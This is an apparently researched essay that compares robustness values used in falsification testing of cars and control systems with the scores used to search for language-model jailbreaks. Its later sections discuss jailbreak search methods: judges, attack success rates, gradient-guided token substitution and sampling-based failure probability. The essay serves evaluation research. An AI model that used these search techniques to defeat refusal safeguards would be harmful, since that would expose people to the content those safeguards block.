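# The Missing Quantitative Robustness Measure for Language Model Failures

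## Falsification and the robustness value

Falsification is a form of testing in which engineers search for an input that makes a system violate a stated requirement. It was developed for cars, aircraft and other physical machines controlled by software, and it mostly runs in simulation. The search is usually guided by a robustness value, which is calculated for each simulated run from a requirement written in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for requirements on quantities that change over time. The value is positive if the run met the requirement and negative if it did not, and its magnitude is larger the further the run stayed from the borderline. Developers of language models run similar searches for prompts that make a model produce text it should not, but they have no agreed counterpart of the robustness value. Their tools instead optimise the likelihood of a chosen reply,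 the probability that the model refuses, or a classifier's score. The robustness value has more than one use, and whether these substitutes are good enough depends on how well they serve those uses.

Suppose a car must stay below 100 mph for 30 seconds, and two test drives peak at 92 and 99 mph. Both pass, and a tester who records only "pass" has no reason to try something like the second drive next rather than something like the first. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, start from a similar pair of signals. They require that whenever the signal drops below −10, it rises above 10 within 2 time units. Both signals meet this requirement, but one barely does, and a bounded amount of noise is enough to make it fail.

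When failures are common, random inputs will soon find one. But in a mature product failures can be extremely rare, which makes random search slow or hopeless. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) gives this as the reason for scoring every run by how safe it was, including the runs that pass.

### The parts of a falsification problem

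A system here is anything that takes an input and produces a trace, the recorded behaviour of one run. Abbas, Fainekos and colleagues (2011), in *Probabilistic Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, treat it as a function from a starting state and an input signal to an output signal, and assume that it is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same trace. The tester can run the system and observe its output without knowing how it works inside. The specification is a requirement that every trace either satisfies or violates. An input whose trace violates the specification is a counterexample, and falsification is the search for one.

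Corso and colleagues describe two tasks related to falsification. One is finding the most likely failure, given a model of which inputs the real environment tends to produce, and the other is estimating the probability that a failure occurs. If a falsifier finds no failure, that does not prove the system is safe. Proving safety requires formal verification, which often cannot handle large systems.

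A standard problem from ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition in which eight falsification tools took part in 2026, illustrates what such a search involves. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated car with an automatic transmission. The tool controls the throttle and brake, and one requirement is that the car's speed stay below 120 for the first 20 seconds. In *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026), a language model proposes the inputs for this problem. Each input consists of seven throttle settings and three brake settings spread over 50 seconds, so the search runs over ten numbers. Full throttle at the first three settings and none afterwards, with no braking, takes the car to 119.6 within the first 20 seconds. The car passes 120 shortly afterwards, when the requirement no longer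 applies. Full throttle at all seven settings takes it to 120.2 at the 20-second mark, which is a counterexample.

### How signal temporal logic computes the number

The basic parts of an STL formula are predicates, such as "speed is below 100" or "altitude is above 0", which compare a signal with a threshold at a single moment. The connectives "and", "or" and "not" combine predicates, and the operators "always" and "eventually" extend them over an interval of time. The operator "until" requires one condition to hold up to the moment another becomes true, and "always" and "eventually" can be defined from it.

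To compute a formula's robustness, the engineer first writes each predicate as a quantity that should not fall below zero. For example, "speed below 100" becomes 100 − speed. The value of that quantity at a given moment is the predicate's robustness at that moment, and fixed rules combine these values into one number for the whole formula.

| Formula | Condition | Robustness value |
|---|---|---|
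| predicate f ≥ 0 | f is at least zero now | f |
| not A | A fails | minus the value of A |
| A and B | both hold | the smaller of the two values |
| A or B | at least one holds | the larger of the two values |
| always A, over an interval | A holds at every moment | the smallest value of A in the interval |
| eventually A, over an interval | A holds at some moment | the largest value of A in the interval |

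The rules are less arbitrary than they look. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, observe that ordinary true-or-false logic already obeys them if true counts as +1 and false as −1. "And" then takes the minimum, "or" takes the maximum, and "not" changes the sign. The quantitative version applies the same rules to the value of f instead of only its sign. Researchers have proposed other ways of combining the values, but minimum and maximum remain the standard.

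For the speed requirement the formula reads "always, from 0 to 30 seconds, speed < 100". The predicate has the value 100 − speed at each moment, and "always" keeps the smallest of these. With ρ (rho), the customary symbol for the robustness value,

ρ = min over 0 ≤ t ≤ 30 of (100 − speed(t)) = 100 − peak speed.

A drive that peaks at 92 mph gets a robustness value of 8, one that peaks at 99 gets 1, and one that peaks at 103 gets −3. The value depends only on the drive's top speed, so a car that touches 103 for an instant gets the same −3 as a car that cruises at 103 for twenty seconds.

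A longer formula is evaluated from the inside out. Corso and colleagues give a collision-avoidance rule that two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally (h) and less than 100 feet apart vertically (v) at the same moment. The robustness of "not (h < 500 and v < 100)" at each moment is the larger of h − 500 and v − 100, and "always" takes the smallest value that this quantity reaches during the flight. If the aircraft are 400 feet apart horizontally and 130 feet apart vertically at the worst moment, the two terms are −100 and 30, so the flight satisfies the rule by a margin of 30 feet even though the horizontal separation was below 500 feet.

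### Why the number is a distance

So far, 8, 1 and −3 are just numbers calculated from a set of rules. Fainekos and Pappas showed why they can be read as distances, working in metric temporal logic, a close relative of STL. Donzé and Maler restated the result for STL.

Here, the distance between two signals is the largest gap between them at any moment. The robustness degree of a signal that satisfies the requirement is its distance to the set of signals that violate it. For a signal that violates the requirement, the degree is the negative of its distance to the set of signals that satisfy it. A disturbance smaller than the degree's magnitude therefore cannot change whether the signal satisfies the requirement.

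The catch is that nobody can, in general, write down the set of violating signals, so the degree is a definition without a procedure. The min/max rules are the procedure. Fainekos and Pappas call their result the robustness estimate and prove that it never exceeds the degree in size:

|estimate| ≤ |degree|.

So if a trace has a nonzero value ε, every signal that always stays less than |ε| away from it gets the same verdict. The drive that peaked at 99 mph has the value 1, so any drive whose speed differs from that one's by less than 1 mph at every moment also passes, including drives that nobody has simulated. Similarly, if bounded disturbances move the system's signals by at most δ, and the undisturbed trace has a value greater than δ, all the disturbed signals satisfy the requirement too.

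The robustness value is also sound, meaning that a trace satisfies the specification if its value is positive and violates it if its value is negative. A value of zero can mean either. For example, a drive that peaks at exactly 100 mph has a value of 0 under both "below 100" and "at most 100", but it violates the first and satisfies the second.

The estimate can be much smaller than the degree. Fainekos and Pappas take a signal that stays at 0 forever and require that it always lie either between −1 and 2 or between −2 and 1. Together the two ranges allow everything between −2 and 2, so the signal is 2 away from violation. But the rules treat each range separately. The nearest edge of each range is 1 away from 0, and the rule for "or" takes the larger of the two distances, so the estimate is 1, half the true distance. If the requirement is instead "always at least 0 or at most 0", no signal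 can violate it, so the degree is infinite, but the estimate is 0. The rules may understate a margin but never overstate one. The estimate equals the degree when a trace satisfies a formula built only from predicates, "and" and "always", such as the speed requirement.

The meaning of a margin of 1 depends on how the engineer wrote the predicate. Donzé and Maler state their version of the guarantee in terms of the predicate's own quantity f, and the speed limit could also be written as 100² − speed². The 99 mph drive would then have a margin of 199 instead of 1. The verdict and the ranking of the three drives would stay the same, but the margin would be in squared miles per hour, which is hard for an engineer to interpret without converting it back.

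A larger gap is that the robustness value does not measure how well a signal tolerates changes in timing. Donzé and Maler consider the requirement that a signal rise above zero at some point within a window. One signal stays positive for much of the window, another has a single short spike, and a third rises only just before the deadline. All three get the same value because they reach the same height, but a slight delay would make the third fail. This does not contradict the guarantee, because a steep signal that arrives slightly late differs greatly from the original around the rise. To measure tolerance to such shifts, Donzé and Maler define a time robustness, which is how much earlier or later the threshold crossings can come before the verdict changes, and they combine it with the margin in value. Schön and Lindemann (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Robustness of Temporal Logic Tasks using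 Multi-Objective Reasoning*, warn against just quoting the two margins side by side. A signal that tolerates either disturbance alone may not tolerate both at once, so they compute the whole set of trade-offs between the two.

### One number, three jobs

The sign of the robustness value gives a verdict, its size certifies a margin, and the order in which it ranks traces guides a search. These three uses are easy to confuse because they all rely on the same number.

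*Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification* (Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini, 2019) describes the usual search loop. The tool runs an input, computes the robustness value of the trace, and uses all the inputs and values so far to propose another input predicted to score lower. It stops when a value drops below zero or when it reaches its simulation limit. Almost any optimiser that does not need derivatives can propose the inputs. An early version, in *Monte-Carlo techniques for falsification of temporal properties of non-linear hybrid systems* by Nghiem, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, used a random walk over the inputs. The later work by Abbas and colleagues explains that such a walk helps because, over many steps, it visits inputs with low values more often than inputs with high ones. If nothing fails, their tool still returns the passing run with the lowest value,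 which shows a designer where the safety margin is smallest.

Only the verdict and the margin are backed by a theorem. The margin guarantee applies to traces, but the search varies inputs, which the system turns into traces. An input with a value of 1 is therefore not guaranteed to be closer to a counterexample than an input with a value of 8, and small changes to it are not guaranteed to lead to lower values. Both are usually true because physical systems tend to respond smoothly, which is a property of the systems and not of the robustness value.

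Zhang and colleagues describe a case in which the robustness value has the correct sign but is a poor guide for the search. The speed must be above 20 whenever the engine runs above 4,000 revolutions per minute (rpm). At each moment, the value for this requirement is the larger of 4,000 − rpm and speed − 20. With the engine at 3,000 rpm and the speed at 5, the terms are 1,000 and −15, so the value is 1,000. No plausible change in speed would alter that value, so it gives the search no information about the speed half of the requirement. Measuring the engine in revolutions per hour would make the imbalance sixty times worse, though the sign would still be correct.

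A score can also guide the search without giving a verdict or a margin. ATheNA, one of the tools in the 2026 competition, lets an engineer add a handwritten score to the robustness value. Khandait and colleagues report that for the 120 speed limit, ATheNA gave the robustness value a weight of 0.4 and put the remaining 0.6 on a term that favours high throttle and light braking. For a requirement about how long the car must stay in first gear after shifting into it, the robustness value had a weight of zero. Favouring high throttle is sensible guidance when searching for high speeds, but it doesn't show whether the car broke the limit or by how much. This does no harm, because the STL formula still determines whether the resulting trace is a counterexample. A bare pass/fail score gives a perfect verdict, but it is identical for all passing inputs, so the search has no direction to follow across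 this flat region.

A score for text may likewise do one of these jobs well and another badly, so each needs its own test.

### The vocabulary of language models

A language model takes a prompt and produces a reply. It handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score, the logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A function called the softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

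p(token i) = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

A decoding rule then picks one token and appends it to the text, and the computation repeats until the reply ends. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so in principle a prompt has exactly one reply. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature divides the logits before the softmax, and raising it makes improbable tokens more likely.

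The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. These products quickly become tiny, so people add the logarithms of the token probabilities instead. A reply of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 has a probability of 0.36 and a log-probability of about −1.02. Anyone who has the model's weights can compute these numbers for any reply, including one the model would almost never produce, but users of a commercial service often see only the text.

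In falsification terms, the model with its settings is the system, the prompt is the input and the generated text is the trace. If the model can also act, by running code or sending messages, its actions are part of the trace too. With greedy decoding, the system is deterministic, as Abbas and colleagues assume. With sampling, a single prompt leads to a probability distribution over replies, some of which may be failures while others are harmless. We therefore need the prompt's failure probability, which is the chance that a sampled reply is a failure. Every calculation above also began by subtracting a measured quantity from a threshold, and text has neither.

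Most of the published searches look for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to comply with a request its developer trained it to refuse. A refusal often comes in the first few words of the reply. The specification for such a search is something like "the model gives no real help with this harmful request", which no formula can check, so a judge checks it instead. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) defines a judge as a function that takes the request and the reply and returns 1 for a successful attack and 0 otherwise. The judge can be a person, a search for fixed phrases, or a second language model. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish the judge from the true criterion, which it only approximates. This gap does not arise in STL, where the formula is the criterion.

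Two automated judges appear very often. One is the classifier released with *HarmBench* (2024), a benchmark whose first evaluation covered 18 attack methods and 33 models. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) describes this classifier as a language model trained to approximate human judgments. The other is the StrongREJECT scorer, from *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024). The scorer gives a refusal 0 and rates any other reply between 0 and 1 by how specific and convincing it is.

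Researchers usually summarise a test by its attack success rate, the share of test requests for which the search produced a reply judged a failure. The rate counts requests, whatever the number of attempts behind each, and so it depends heavily on how many attempts the tester allows. If a sampled reply fails with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in K independent samples is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

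Chouldechova and colleagues examine a published comparison in which one attack had a success rate of 0.89 and another had 0.31. The first attack sampled 392 replies for each request, while the second sampled one reply to its final prompt. A model that fails with probability 0.01 on each reply, whatever the request, would have an attack success rate of about 1 percent if one reply is sampled per request, and about 98 percent if 392 are sampled and any failure among them counts as a successful attack.

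## Control-system experiments with coarse, flat and wrong measures

No theorem guarantees that a lower robustness value brings a search closer to a failure, so engineers have to measure by experiment how much the value helps. The clearest experiments keep the system, the requirement and the optimiser fixed and change only the score the optimiser minimises. In *A General Framework for Robust Quantitative Semantics of Signal Temporal Logic*, Chen, Vargas de Mendonça and colleagues compared eleven such scores in Breach, a widely used falsification tool.

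### Keeping only the sign

The crudest of the eleven measures scores every passing run 100 and every failing run −100. All passing runs therefore get the same score, and nearly the same happens when a judge scores almost every language model reply 0 or 1. Chen and colleagues compared this measure with the standard min/max robustness value on five simulated systems. They always used the Nelder-Mead optimiser, which keeps a small set of trial inputs and repeatedly tries to replace the worst one. It could run the simulation up to 500 times, or 1,000 times for the last system in the table.

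| System and requirement | Runs to first failure, standard value | Runs to first failure, constant score |
|---|---|---|
| Car with automatic transmission: speed never exceeds 100 mph | 65 | 205 |
| Engine controller: air/fuel ratio stays in range | 43 | 63 |
| Projectile: never enters a small, distant area | 26 | 127 |
| Vehicle making one turn: avoids an obstacle | 55 | 178 |
| Vehicle steered in eleven steps: avoids an obstacle | 352 | 560 |

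With the constant score, the optimiser needed one and a half to five times as many runs. It still found a failure every time, because it keeps trying inputs and the sign is enough to recognise a failure. The study reports one count per pairing, so small differences in the table mean little.

Chen and colleagues also repeated part of an earlier experiment on the transmission model, with ten searches per requirement and at most 300 runs in each. For requirement AT1, the limit of 120 over the first 20 seconds, 8 of the 10 searches using the standard value found a failure, and none of those using the constant score did. Most of the other requirements were much easier, and the standard value often lost its advantage on them. Every search succeeded on the four requirements about how long the car stays in a gear after shifting into it. For first gear, the constant score needed 8 runs on average,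 against 34 for the standard value. If roughly one input in eight fails, guidance can save very few runs. The constant score was also faster for third and fourth gear, and slower only for second.

The same pattern appears with a different optimiser. In *Enhancing Temporal Logic Falsification with Specification Transformation and Valued Booleans*, Lidén Eddeland, Claessen and colleagues (2020) used simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse input to avoid getting stuck. They ran 20 searches per setting, each with up to 1,000 simulations. One requirement is that the engine must reach 2,000 rpm within T seconds, so a counterexample has to keep it below that speed for the whole period, which gets harder as T grows. At 20 seconds, 20 searches succeeded with the standard value and 14 with the constant score. At 30 seconds the figures were 19 and 3, and at 40 seconds they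 were 14 and 0.

Another of their requirements says that the car must not reach fourth gear within T seconds. With T at 4.5 seconds, the standard value succeeded 9 times and the constant score 11 times. At 5 seconds, they succeeded 17 and 16 times. The results should be similar, because their definition gives a comparison such as "gear = 4" the same magnitude whether it is true or false, which makes the standard value itself a constant score for this requirement. The gap between 9 and 11 is presumably chance. Lidén Eddeland and colleagues point out that earlier work had overlooked this baseline. On some of their requirements, falsification was no better than random testing, which can only be noticed by running the comparison.

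### Measures that found nothing

Searches using two of the eleven scores that Chen and colleagues tested found no failure on any of the five systems, a worse result than with the constant score. One of the two scores replaces every operation in the robustness rules with a minimum. It is sound, but Chen and colleagues found that it stayed at zero throughout the search.

A sound score can still be zero everywhere, because soundness allows a zero for both passing and failing runs. Under the definitions for "always below 100 mph", every passing drive gets zero, and a failing drive gets a negative score only if it is above 100 mph at every moment. This score therefore gave the optimiser no direction, and the tool would also have missed almost any failure it came across. The constant score gives no more direction than this one, but it does register failures.

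The other unsuccessful score was unsound. It adapts a published measure for designing controllers, which replaces minimum and maximum with smooth approximations and adds up margins over time to reward a run for satisfying a requirement for longer. The measure was published with a proof of soundness, but Chen and colleagues found a counterexample. Their signal has the values 1, 3 and −5, and the requirement forbids the signal from staying at or above 0 until it reaches 2. The signal violates this at its second step. But the measure adds up how far each step was from completing the forbidden pattern, which is 1 for the first step, 0 for the second and 7 for the third. These distances add 8 to the score and the completed pattern subtracts only 1, so the violating signal gets a passing score of 7.

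In the experiments this score changed from run to run but never fell below zero. Chen and colleagues suggest that the search may have passed over real failures because they had positive scores. Rescoring the same runs with the original formula would show whether that happened or whether the score led the optimiser to the wrong parts of the search space. Either way, soundness and guidance are different requirements, and a tool can meet them separately, as ATheNA does with its handwritten scores.

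A third score found failures on all five systems but was sometimes slower than searching with no guidance. It needed 348 runs on the projectile and 358 on the vehicle making one turn, while the constant score, which gives no guidance, needed 127 and 178. The third score comes from TeLEx, a tool that learns requirements from examples of good behaviour and therefore favours requirements that the examples only just satisfy. With Chen and colleagues' settings, a predicate with a margin of 1 scores about 0.36, while one with a margin of 40 scores about 0.025. An optimiser looking for low scores may therefore choose the second, even though it is much safer.

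### Accurate margins that lead away from failure

The TeLEx score misleads because it distorts the margin, but an undistorted margin can also mislead. Lidén Eddeland and colleagues built a small system to show this. It has two inputs between 0 and 1 and one output, which must not be negative. The output is 2((u₁ + 1)² + (u₂ + 1)²) unless both inputs reach a threshold, in which case it is −2(u₁ + u₂) − 5.

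With a threshold of 0.9, the failures fill one corner, which is 1 percent of the possible inputs. The output is 4 when both inputs are 0, rises to about 14.3 when both are 0.89, and drops to −8.6 when both are 0.9. The robustness value here is the output, so its sign is right and its size is the true margin, but an optimiser that follows it downhill moves away from the corner. Searches using this standard value succeeded 3 times out of 20, while those using the constant score succeeded all 20 times, after 373 runs on average.

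This system is contrived, but something similar happened on a standard model of an engine controller that was not designed to defeat the search. Zhang, Ernst and colleagues (2018), in *Two-Layered Falsification of Hybrid Systems Guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search*, looked for cases in which the air/fuel ratio stays more than 1 percent off its target for four seconds. Random inputs succeeded in 10 of 10 attempts. Breach, guided by the robustness value, succeeded in 3, 0 and 6 of 10 with three optimisers. The study does not explain why the guided search did so badly.

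Lidén Eddeland and colleagues also tried a score with the correct sign and a random magnitude. It did worse than the constant score on every example in their paper. Random magnitudes mislead the optimiser by ranking some passing inputs above others arbitrarily, whereas a constant score ranks them all equally.

There may be no best measure even for a single system and requirement. Lidén Eddeland and colleagues changed only the range of allowed inputs on a model of an analogue-to-digital converter. With the narrowest range, the constant score succeeded 20 times out of 20 and the standard value 12. With the widest range, the constant score succeeded 4 times and the standard value 20.

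### The scale problem

When a requirement joins two quantities, one margin can hide the other, as engine speed hid the car's speed in the earlier "whenever" example. This also happens with "and". Suppose the car must stay below both a speed limit and an engine-speed limit, and a drive comes within 8 mph of the first and 400 rpm of the second. The robustness value is the smaller margin, 8. If the next drive has the same top speed but comes within 100 rpm of the engine limit, the value is still 8. The second drive is much closer to breaking the engine limit, but the value gives the optimiser no way to rank it higher. Zhang and colleagues, in their work on bandits, call this the scale problem.

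One possible fix is to rescale the units so that both margins have a similar size. Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of rescaling on a requirement that speed stay below 134 and engine speed below 4,780 rpm. They multiplied the speed and its limit by various factors, which doesn't change which drives pass. The table shows the number of successful searches out of 30 for Breach and for the method they propose.

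| Speed multiplied by | Breach | Bandit method |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 30 | 29 |
| 1 | 15 | 27 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 27 |

A careful tester would multiply the speed margins by 10 to bring the two quantities onto a similar scale, but over five versions of the requirement, this reduced Breach's average from 11.2 successes to 0.4. When Zhang and colleagues monitored Breach on a nearly identical requirement, they found that it was searching for violations of the engine limit, which this car cannot exceed. Shrinking the speed margins had the opposite effect, because the minimum then nearly always came from the half of the requirement that could fail. Good scaling therefore depends on knowing which half can fail, and a tester usually doesn't know that in advance.

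The bandit method tries to lower the robustness value of one half of the requirement at a time, so it does not combine the two margins. It is named after the problem of a gambler who must learn which of several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") pays best. The reward for trying a half is the fraction by which its value has fallen from its highest level so far. A fall from 8 to 6 gives a reward of 0.25, and a fall from 400 to 100 gives 0.75. Changing the units does not affect these rewards. The method mostly chooses the half with the higher average reward, but it adds a bonus for a half that it has rarely tried.

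This works directly for "and", because breaking either half breaks the requirement. For "or", both halves have to fail at the same moment, so the method scores each half only at moments when the other is already failing. On average, it also did better than Breach on requirements that nobody had rescaled, but it only handles requirements with two parts.

Tree search, which Zhang and colleagues had introduced a year earlier, keeps the standard value but makes the optimiser spread its attempts. It divides the drive into five periods and the throttle and brake settings for each period into 15 regions. It builds a tree of choices between regions, runs an ordinary optimiser inside the chosen regions, and returns to branches that gave low values or have had few visits.

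One test requirement was that the car either stay below 100 for the first 29 seconds or stay above 65 during the last second. To violate it, the car has to go fast and then brake. The score for an "or" is the larger of the two margins, so a drive that climbs to 95 and stays there gets 30 from the second condition, and one that climbs to 99 and stays there gets 34. The faster drive is closer to breaking the first condition, but its score indicates that it is further from a violation. Breach found a violation in 4 of 10 attempts with one of its three optimisers and in none with the other two, and random inputs never produced one. Tree search found a violation in 7 or 8 of 10 attempts with each optimiser, but it was slower. With the one optimiser that had worked in Breach, successful searches took about 13 minutes instead of three and a half.

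A third remedy changes the rule for "and" itself. In the additive measure that Lidén Eddeland and colleagues tested, two satisfied conditions with margins x and y get the combined value

1 / (1/x + 1/y).

The first drive above, with margins of 8 and 400, now gets 7.84, and the second, with margins of 8 and 100, gets 7.41. The progress on engine speed now lowers the result, but only by as much as cutting the speed margin by about half a mile per hour would. The smaller margin dominates by design, since a condition that is close to failing is usually the better target, but the result still depends on the units used for each margin.

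On a requirement that combines five conditions about gears, the additive measure succeeded 15 times out of 20 and the standard value 4 times. On another, about engine speed in fourth gear within a narrow band of throttle settings, the additive measure succeeded 19 times and the standard value never succeeded. But "always" is a long chain of "and"s over time, so the additive measure can give a drive that almost fails a better score than a safer one if the first drive has large margins the rest of the time. On the engine controller, the standard value did better, with 9 successes against 7 in one typical setting.

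### Flags in requirements and programs

None of these rules helps much when the quantities are yes-or-no. Zhang and colleagues tested the requirement that speed be at least 20 whenever the car is in third gear, and treated "in third gear" as true or false. Until the car reaches third gear, the robustness value gives no guidance. Random inputs succeeded in all 10 attempts, while Breach's three optimisers succeeded in 6, 10 and 0.

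One remedy is to add a quantity that varies. *Time Robustness in MTL and Expressivity in Hybrid System Falsification* (Akazaki and Hasuo, 2015) does this for the requirement that the car not reach fourth gear within T seconds. It adds a term for how long the car stays out of fourth gear between T and 10 seconds, averaged over that period. With T = 4, a car that shifts into fourth after 9 seconds gets about 0.83 on this term, and one that shifts after 5 seconds gets about 0.17, so the optimiser can work towards earlier shifts.

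Successes at T = 4 rose from 0 to 17 out of 20. Lidén Eddeland and colleagues later ran the same requirement at T = 4 with the standard, additive and constant scores, and every search failed. Averaging positive and negative values together can let a large positive margin in one place cancel a violation in another, so Akazaki and Hasuo total the two separately.

Software testers have the same difficulty with ordinary programs and call it the flag problem. Suppose a tester wants an input that makes a program take the branch "if total = 500". The usual score is the branch distance, which measures how far the condition is from being true. Here it is the absolute difference between the total and 500, so an input that gives 480 has a distance of 20 and is better than one that gives 3. But programmers often compare the total with 500 earlier, store the result in a true-or-false variable (a flag),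 and test only the flag at the branch. The inputs that give 480 and 3 then have the same distance, so the distance can't guide the search.

Testers respond by rewriting the program, which is called a testability transformation. They replace the flag with the original comparison, search for an input using the rewritten version, and then run that input on the real program. Because the input is checked on the real program, the rewrite only has to preserve what the search needs. Flags that a loop updates many times are harder to remove, since no single comparison can replace them.

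Lidén Eddeland and colleagues did something very similar for requirements at the carmaker Volvo. Engineers there draw requirements as block diagrams that output 1 if the requirement holds and 0 if it does not. A search that uses only this output has no score between 1 and 0, so the researchers wrote a program that translates the diagrams into STL formulas over the original signals, such as engine speed and vehicle speed. It converted 94 requirements for two models of electric-vehicle parts, and Volvo began to run falsification on both models continuously. The paper does not report how many more failures this found. Where a block computes something that STL cannot express, the program treats the block's output as another signal, so some 0-or-1 outputs can remain in the formulas.

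String comparisons are flags too, because two strings are either equal or not. Testers replace the comparison with a string distance, often the number of single-character edits needed to turn one string into the other. If a program waits for the command "delete", the input "delate" is one edit away and "remove" is four. The similar meaning of "remove" doesn't matter, because the program compares characters and the tester can read the expected string in the code.

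## Why text has no ready-made distance to failure, and what theory offers instead

String distance works for a program that waits for the command "delete" because only one string will do. A requirement such as "the model gives no real help with this harmful request" rules out too many replies to list. Engineers can't list every signal that violates a requirement either, but they get around this because control systems have four properties, none of which language models reliably have: a distance between outputs that tracks the requirement, predicates that come from a numerical function, a single trace for each input, and, in most cases, small effects from small changes to the input.

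### Distances between replies

Fainekos and Pappas require only that the distance be a metric, which means that it is zero only between identical points, it is the same in both directions, and a route through a third point is never shorter than the direct one. The robustness of a predicate at a given moment is the distance from the signal's value to the edge of the set of values that satisfy the predicate, with a minus sign if the signal's value lies outside that set. The theorem does not require these values to be numbers.

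In principle, text does have a suitable distance. The Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of single-character edits that turn one text into another, is a metric. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), a review of research on how sharply neural networks respond to changes in their input, presents it as a sound basis for studying language models. One could define the robustness of a harmless reply as the number of edits to the nearest harmful reply. Any text reachable with fewer edits would then be guaranteed to be harmless too.

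But this number would be of little use to a tester. "Do not mix these cleaners" is only four edits from "Do mix these cleaners", and much further from "Keep these cleaners apart". A short refusal is thousands of edits from a page of harmful instructions simply because the page is long, and it would be just as far away if the model had been on the verge of complying. Even a metric that puts any two different texts at a distance of 1 satisfies the theorem, but it gives every harmless reply 1 and every harmful reply −1, which is a pass/fail score.

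The usual alternative is to compare meanings. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts about similar things get similar lists. People usually compare two lists by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two sentences using an embedding model called SONAR. One says additional funding "may be available" for certain grants, and the other says it "may very well be available". Their similarity is 0.96. Negating one of them raised the similarity to 0.98, so if distance is 1 minus similarity, reversing the meaning of one sentence halved the distance between them.

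*Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports the same weakness for pairs as short as "I go to school" and "I do not go to school". A reasonable minimum, which *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) uses as its target, is that a text should be closer to its paraphrase than to its negation, and that paper finds that leading general-purpose embeddings have only limited awareness of negation. Both papers also propose remedies. One trains the embedding model further on synthetic examples, and the other gives more weight to the parts of the embedding that carry information about negation. Negation may therefore be a fixable defect. (One minus the cosine similarity is not a true metric either. For vectors at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the two short steps measure 0.29 each and the direct route measures 1. The angle itself does not have this problem.)

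Better embeddings would still leave a harder problem. Instructions that work and a copy with one wrong quantity mean almost the same thing, but only the working instructions give real help. To place the two far apart, an embedding model would have to learn what the requirement is about, and its distance would then be a judge's score in another form.

### Predicates, traces and small changes

Some requirements on text do come with a numerical function. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) study how often a small model trained on children's stories writes something very hard to read. They measure difficulty with the automated readability index, a standard formula for the complexity of a text. The requirement "index below 12" becomes 12 − index, just as "speed below 100" became 100 − speed, and the STL rules then apply. A limit on the length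 of a reply works the same way. But deciding whether a reply gives real help with a harmful request still requires a judge.

When a model samples its replies, a prompt no longer has a single trace. Greedy decoding gives one reply per prompt, but that reply can be harmless even when the model has a substantial chance of producing a harmful one under sampling. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) gave 100 harmful requests to four open models, and none produced a harmful reply under greedy decoding. They then followed the most probable alternative tokens at each step and added up the probability of the continuations that a judge called harmful. The total was 0.211 for Mistral-7B and between 0.002 and 0.004 for the other three. These are not complete failure probabilities, because the method leaves out improbable branches, but they separate models that looked identical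 under greedy decoding.

Small changes are also harder to make in text. Pressing the throttle 1 percent harder gives nearly the same drive, but a token can't be changed by 1 percent. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, note that minor tweaks to a prompt are usually enough to get past a model's training to refuse. A tester who has the model's weights can treat a token as a blend of several tokens and compute a gradient, the direction in which the score changes fastest. But the model runs on whole tokens, so the gradient only suggests which replacements to try.

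For small classifiers, researchers can sometimes prove that a few edits to a text will not change its predicted category. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) calculates a bound on how much a single edit can change the scores of a convolutional text classifier, and trains classifiers to keep this bound low. If the top category's score leads by enough, a small number of edits cannot change the prediction. This is a certified margin in the same sense as in STL. On AG-News, a collection of news articles sorted by topic, the classifier was correct and provably stable for 38.80 percent of texts under one edit and 13.93 percent under two. The guarantee therefore covers far fewer texts when two edits are allowed, even for a small network that chooses among only a few topics. For a judge, such a guarantee would show that a few edits cannot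 change the verdict, but not that the verdict is correct.

### Failure probability

Theory offers another way to grade prompts, which needs no distance between replies. If J(x, y) is 1 when reply y to prompt x is a failure and 0 otherwise, the failure probability is

p(x) = Σ_y P(y | x) · J(x, y).

Kapoor and colleagues call the same quantity harmful reachability when replies are capped at a fixed length. It needs no numerical predicate, because each reply only needs a verdict, and its definition includes the many possible traces. It is a score for the prompt, whereas the robustness value is a score for a trace.

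Like the robustness degree, p(x) is easier to define than to compute. A model with a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens has more than 10^40 possible ten-token replies, which is too many to sum over, so testers have to estimate p(x). The simplest way is to sample replies and count the failures.

Many judges output a score between 0 and 1 instead of a verdict. Geisler and colleagues propose to search for the prompt with the highest expected score over the model's replies, and they show when this is the same as maximising failure probability. The judge has to be calibrated, meaning that its score for a reply is the probability that the reply is harmful. Then

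Σ_y P(y | x) · score(x, y) = Σ_y P(y | x) · P(harmful | x, y) = P(harmful | x).

A weaker condition gives the same result. Suppose that, among the replies to a prompt that receive a given score, the fraction that are harmful equals that score, so one in five replies scoring 0.2 is harmful. The mean score then equals the fraction of all replies to the prompt that are harmful. But the condition has to hold for the replies to that particular prompt. A judge's developer usually checks calibration on a large mixed collection of replies, and a search can easily lead to prompts whose replies differ greatly from those in the collection.

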